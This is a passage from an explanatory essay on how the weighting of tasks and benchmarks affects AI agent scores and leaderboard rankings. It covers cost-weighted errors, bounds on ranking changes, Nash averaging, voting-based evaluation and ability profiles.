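| Number in every 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Cost of a mistake | $20 | $10,000 |
| Agent C's error rate | 1% | 50% |
| Agent D's error rate | 4% | 5% |

C handles 98.5% of requests correctly and D handles 96.0%, so C scores higher if the firm weights requests only by frequency. But C's mistakes cost the firm about $50,200 per 1,000 requests, and D's cost about $5,800. Fraudulent requests get 1% of the weight when the firm weights by frequency, and about 83% when it weights by frequency times cost. Tooby and Cosmides combined frequency and consequences in much the same way when they defined the ancestral environment.

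The firm doesn't need exact figures to make this choice. D is cheaper as long as a successful fraud costs more than $132. If a fraud costs $10,000, D is cheaper as long as at least about one request in 7,500 is fraudulent. People who disagree widely about both numbers could still agree on D. Reporting frequencies and costs separately lets readers do this calculation with their own estimates.

Multiplying frequency by cost assumes that losses add up. If one successful fraud would bankrupt the firm, the firm may want to set a maximum error rate for fraud that applies however well the agent does on everything else.

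### How far new weights can move a score

The *total variation distance*, T, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in weight. In the earlier example with agents A and B, the first test gave pattern prediction, the maze and bargaining weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second gave them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The differences are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so T is 0.6, meaning that 60% of the weight has moved.

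When the weights change, an agent's score changes by at most

T × (highest value − lowest value)

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so some environments gain a total weight of T and others lose the same amount. The gains add at most T × the highest value to the score, and the losses subtract at least T × the lowest value, so the score can rise by at most T × (highest value − lowest value). The same limit applies to a fall, by the same argument with the two sets of weights swapped.

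A's values range from 0.2 to 0.9, so its score could change by at most 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It fell by 0.41. The limit for B is 0.24, and its score rose by 0.23.

The same limit applies to the gap between two agents. A's values minus B's are 0.4 for pattern prediction, 0.2 for the maze and −0.7 for bargaining, and A leads by 0.23 under the first set of weights. The quickest way to reduce this lead is to move weight from pattern prediction, where A does best relative to B, to bargaining, where it does worst. Each unit of weight moved reduces the lead by 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, so the lead disappears after moving 0.23 / 1.1, or about 0.21. The weights are then roughly 0.39, 0.30 and 0.31. A stays ahead after any change that moves less weight than this, whichever environments are involved.

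Some disagreements about the weights don't change which agent leads. Even if all of pattern prediction's weight were moved to the maze, A would still lead by 0.11. A leads whenever bargaining has less than 22% of the weight, and B leads whenever it has more than 36%. Between those figures, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between the maze and pattern prediction.

Environments missing from the test can also change the result. If values lie between 0 and 1, then in the worst case for A, it would score 0 in every missing environment and B would score 1. Even then, A's lead of 0.23 would not be overturned if the missing environments made up less than about 19% of the target population. This bound is useful only if someone can estimate how much is missing.

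These limits take the agents' values as known and fixed. But in WorkWorlds, choosing the files in advance changed how well the models did on the same tasks. The values are also estimates from a limited number of tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures this uncertainty by redrawing a benchmark's tasks many times. It redraws them individually or within each source, which keeps the mix about the same, or it randomly reweights whole sources. Each method assumes something different about how a new version of the benchmark would be put together.

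Reweighting whole sources of tasks can change the ranking, but the paper treats this as a stress test because the tasks came from only 12 software projects in one benchmark and three kinds of customer problem in another.

### How often rankings change

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analyzed the scores of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which averages six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and checked whether the leader under equal weights still came first. They repeated this with weights closer to equal and with more uneven weights.

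| Random weights | Trials in which the leader changed |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
| Moderately different | 19% |
| All possible weights equally likely | 38% |
| Mostly concentrated on a few benchmarks | 63% |

When all weights were equally likely, 23 models came first at least once. The model that led when the six benchmarks had equal weights ranked 441st on one of them, MATH.

The 38% figure comes from random weights, which nobody has defended as a proposal, so it doesn't measure how often a real dispute would change the leader. The 12% and 19% figures are probably more relevant to people who agree that all six benchmarks matter. A change of leader may also make little practical difference if the top models' scores are nearly the same.

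Removing MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, dropped the leader to fourth place, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. MMLU-Pro and BBH, another of the benchmarks, ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so including both had counted nearly the same information twice.

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. They tried every set of four benchmarks. The best set kept about 97% of pairs of models in their original order, and the worst kept about 88%. These results don't establish their conclusion, because they measured the effect of reweighting by changes in which model came first, and the effect of removing benchmarks by changes in the whole ranking. Removing a benchmark is also a form of reweighting, since it sets that benchmark's weight to zero.

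They also proved a limit on how well an average of two benchmarks can represent both. If the two sets of scores have correlation ρ, no weighted average of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Among 188 well-known models, those that did better on MATH tended to do worse on MuSR, a reasoning test (correlation −0.64), so the limit is 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, so the limit is 0.87. An average of the two benchmarks can therefore summarise the whole list fairly well but be a poor guide for someone choosing among the well-known models.

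*AI Cartography* (2026) also found that the top of a ranking can be much less stable than the rest. It estimated a general ability from many benchmarks and reduced the effect of noise. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

Leaderboard rankings can also reflect differences other than the model, because companies often test AI agents with different harnesses and on different sets of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tried to separate the models' contributions from these effects. When it analysed several benchmarks together, the new rankings largely agreed with the published ones on six of them. The agreement was weaker when it analysed each benchmark alone, because there were too few results to separate the effects reliably.

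Lin and Lin tested a way to stop similar benchmarks from gaining extra influence. Their method gives a benchmark less weight if its written description resembles those of many others. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. But their weights predicted results on other benchmarks no better than equal weights did. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a selection of ten improved predictions under both methods.

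*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how language models adjust their style to a prompt, reports how its ranking depends on the weights. Switching to equal weights left about 96% of pairs of models in the same order. The same four models stayed at the top under every combination of weights its authors tried, but the authors warn that the order of the top three depends on the weights. Reporting this is more useful than giving a bare ranking, because readers can see which differences to ignore.

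### Worst cases and Nash averaging

A worst-case score is an agent's lowest value in any environment, so it needs no weights. A's is 0.2 and B's is 0.5, so B ranks higher. This score suits someone who can't accept failure anywhere, but it doesn't reflect what an agent does well. One impossible task would give every agent a score of 0. The lowest of many estimates is also likely to be low partly by chance, so an agent may look worse just because it was tested on more tasks.

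A less extreme option is to find each agent's lowest score across the weights that people consider reasonable. If those are all the weights within 0.1 of the first set, A's lowest score is 0.73 and B's is 0.53, so A wins.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposed *Nash averaging*, which uses a game to set the weights. One imaginary player chooses a mix of agents to maximize the average score, while the other chooses a mix of environments to minimize it. The weights are the second player's mix at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only their own mix.

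For A and B, the weights are 64% for pattern prediction, 36% for bargaining and zero for the maze, and both agents score about 0.65. Adding an exact copy of the pattern-prediction task wouldn't change their scores, because the two copies would share the 64%. In the earlier example, which used a plain average, adding a second pattern-prediction task put A ahead. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted this property so that testers could include every available task without worrying about duplicates.

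Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The agents included a human player, one that acted at random and one that did nothing. The human tied with the best programs. They suggested that programs had appeared better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. That may be right, but the tie is weak evidence of equal ability. At an equilibrium, all the agents in the first player's mix get the same score, so the method tends to produce ties at the top.

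Nash averaging also makes the weights depend on which agents take the test. Suppose agent E scores 0.9 in pattern prediction, 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 in bargaining. Because weighting the maze keeps E's score down, adding E to the test raises the maze's weight from zero to 31%, even though the maze and its importance in the real world haven't changed.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reasons for choosing other weights. They also warn that a small change in the data can change the equilibrium abruptly.

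Whether to discount duplicates depends on why they are there. If a designer wrote ten versions of one task because they were easy to write, discounting them makes sense. But if an office does the same job ten times a day, a representative sample should contain it many times. Nash averaging would treat those repetitions as redundant and discard the information about how often the job occurs.

### Treating tasks as voters

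In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combine the rankings using a voting rule. Tasks don't have to share a scale, so a test can include both a race timed in seconds and a quiz scored in points. Testers can give important tasks more votes, so Lanctot and colleagues don't want their method to ignore duplicate tasks the way Nash averaging does.

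Rankings don't show how large the differences are, though. A ranks above B in both tasks other than bargaining, so if bargaining has 40% of the votes, A wins with 60%. But if bargaining has 40% of the weight in an average, B scores higher however the other two tasks split the remaining 60%, because B's lead in bargaining is so large.

Testers also have to choose a voting rule. In one of Lanctot and colleagues' examples, three agents compete in five sports. One agent beats each of the others in a majority of the sports, but only ties for first place when agents are ranked by gold medals. No ordinary voting rule can guarantee two things many people might want: that an agent that beats every other agent head to head always wins, and that an agent that wins on two separate groups of tasks also wins on the combined group.

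Lanctot and colleagues recommend *maximal lotteries*, which provide both by giving each agent a probability of winning instead of always naming one winner. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovered, more general form of this voting method.

Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis uses for GDPval, depend on the mix of competitors, so copies of one competitor can distort the comparison between two others. In another of Lanctot and colleagues' examples, player A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the Elo ratings imply only a 63% chance that A beats C. Lanctot and colleagues report that voting methods predicted results better than Elo in a complex seven-player game.

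### Ability profiles and difficulty curves

Testers can also avoid a single ranking by showing how an agent's success changes with difficulty. Psychologists often use this formula:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. On a question with four options, c is 0.25, so someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success.

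Psychologists usually estimate a question's difficulty from other people's results, so the estimate can change with the people tested. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, tried to estimate difficulty from the policies that succeed. Like Legg and Hutter, he considers an environment hard if only complex policies do well in it and easy if many simple ones do. He tested the idea in tiny artificial worlds made of rows of cells, where he could run large numbers of simple policies. Doing the same for a task like preparing a company's accounts would be much harder.

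Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used written descriptions of difficulty instead. They defined 18 scales, including logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on how much of each they demanded, from 0 to 5 or more. On a sample of these questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

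For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more on any other scale. They defined the model's ability on that scale as the level at which it would succeed half the time. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile.

Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used to measure it. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its overall accuracy to below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level and its ability would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues therefore call ability "invariant to the task distribution".

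This approach can explain results that seem to conflict. The revised version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that were all meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model scored highest on a benchmark that demanded little reasoning and lowest on one that demanded a great deal. The benchmark on which it scored 59.1% demanded less reasoning than the one on which it scored 61.8%, but it also required a lot of scientific knowledge.

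### Where profiles still need weights

Ability stays the same in the Llama example because repeating all the hardest questions equally doesn't change the mix within that level. Profiles therefore don't depend on how many questions there are at each level, but they can change if the mix within a level changes. Suppose half the level-4 science questions are about chemistry and half about astronomy, and a model gets 70% of the first and 30% of the second right. Its success rate at level 4 is 50%. If chemistry made up 80% of the questions, the rate would be 62% and the model's estimated ability would rise.

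Some parts of the profiles also rest on few questions. Only about 300 in the whole collection tested social understanding, and there were few very hard questions to test the best models. Zhou and colleagues fitted each curve with an extra point that assumed no success at level 20, and gave that point half the total weight. The extra point matters most for models that still do well at level 5, because their estimated abilities depend heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the data.

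Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a program could use the ratings to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Its score was the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

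The predictions are useful, and the program outperformed the two alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried on new tasks and benchmarks. But they attribute much of the decline to gaps in their collection, so the choice of questions still matters. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint gives a similar figure for GPT-4o, 0.88, but this is for new questions from familiar tasks and uses the measure described above, not the percentage of correct predictions.

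If each of two models is better on some scales of a profile, ranking them requires someone to decide how much each scale matters. Averaging all 18 scales would give the five knowledge scales about 28% of the weight just because there are five of them.

Predicting performance in use also requires weights. Suppose a profile correctly predicts that a model will complete 95% of an office's routine jobs and 40% of its difficult ones. The model would complete 89.5% of the work in an office where 90% of jobs are routine, but only 67.5% in one where half are routine. Both offices can use the same profile, but each has to find out how often it does each kind of job and how serious a mistake would be.
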